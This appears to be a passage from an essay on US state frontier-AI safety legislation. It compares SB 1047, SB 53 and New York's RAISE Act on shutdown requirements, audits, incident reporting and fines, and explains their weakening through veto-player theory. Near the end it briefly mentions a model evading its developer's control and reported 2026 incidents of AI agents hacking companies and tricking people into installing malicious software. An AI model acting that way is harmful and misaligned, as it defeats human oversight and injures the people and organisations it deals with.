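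California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, but the legislature passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

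Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and not punish whistleblowers.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators agree to amend it afterwards.

| | SB 1047, passed 2024, vetoed | SB 53, enacted 2025 | RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE, with the governor's changes |
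|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of disaster | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

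Legislators had already weakened the bills before the governors acted. In August 2024 they removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for lying to the state from SB 1047, and they limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for changes like these. A draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final bill does not. Early versions of RAISE also required a yearly audit, which legislators removed before the vote.

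Tsebelis's theory describes this well. Majority rule takes the veto away from companies and individual legislators, but a governor still has one, so sponsors have to write a bill the governor will sign. New York's outcome also matches Slapin's point that a reluctant party sets a limit without getting everything it wants. Transformer reported that Hochul's office first proposed replacing almost the whole bill with California's text. But the sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and won a new oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

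Expert advice may also help explain the change, alongside the veto. After rejecting SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report focused mainly on transparency and collecting better evidence. Wiener drew on that report for SB 53. Someone who favours postponing disputes could argue that this order is sensible, because a state that receives incident reports will be better able to judge whether it needs a ban.

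The legislatures also dropped different items than the summits did. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident. This includes help with CBRN weapons and a model that evades its developer's control. The law therefore still covers the gravest risks, but lawmakers dropped the prohibitions attached to them. As in the Seoul pledge, each company describes its own thresholds, but the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its published framework.

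The sponsors now have a new argument, based on the incidents of 2026. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 3 September 2026), lawmakers who led work on three state laws described AI agents that had hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They called this "a warning shot to us all".

State laws also reach companies that the international calls don't. Google and Meta, both based in California, did not sign the Paris Call, but the state's SB 53 applies to them. It already sets a deadline for them to report serious incidents to the state, while the governments and companies that signed in Paris are still considering whether a shared reporting mechanism would help. Congress could override the state laws, which would again leave the United States with only the rules its federal government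 was willing to accept.
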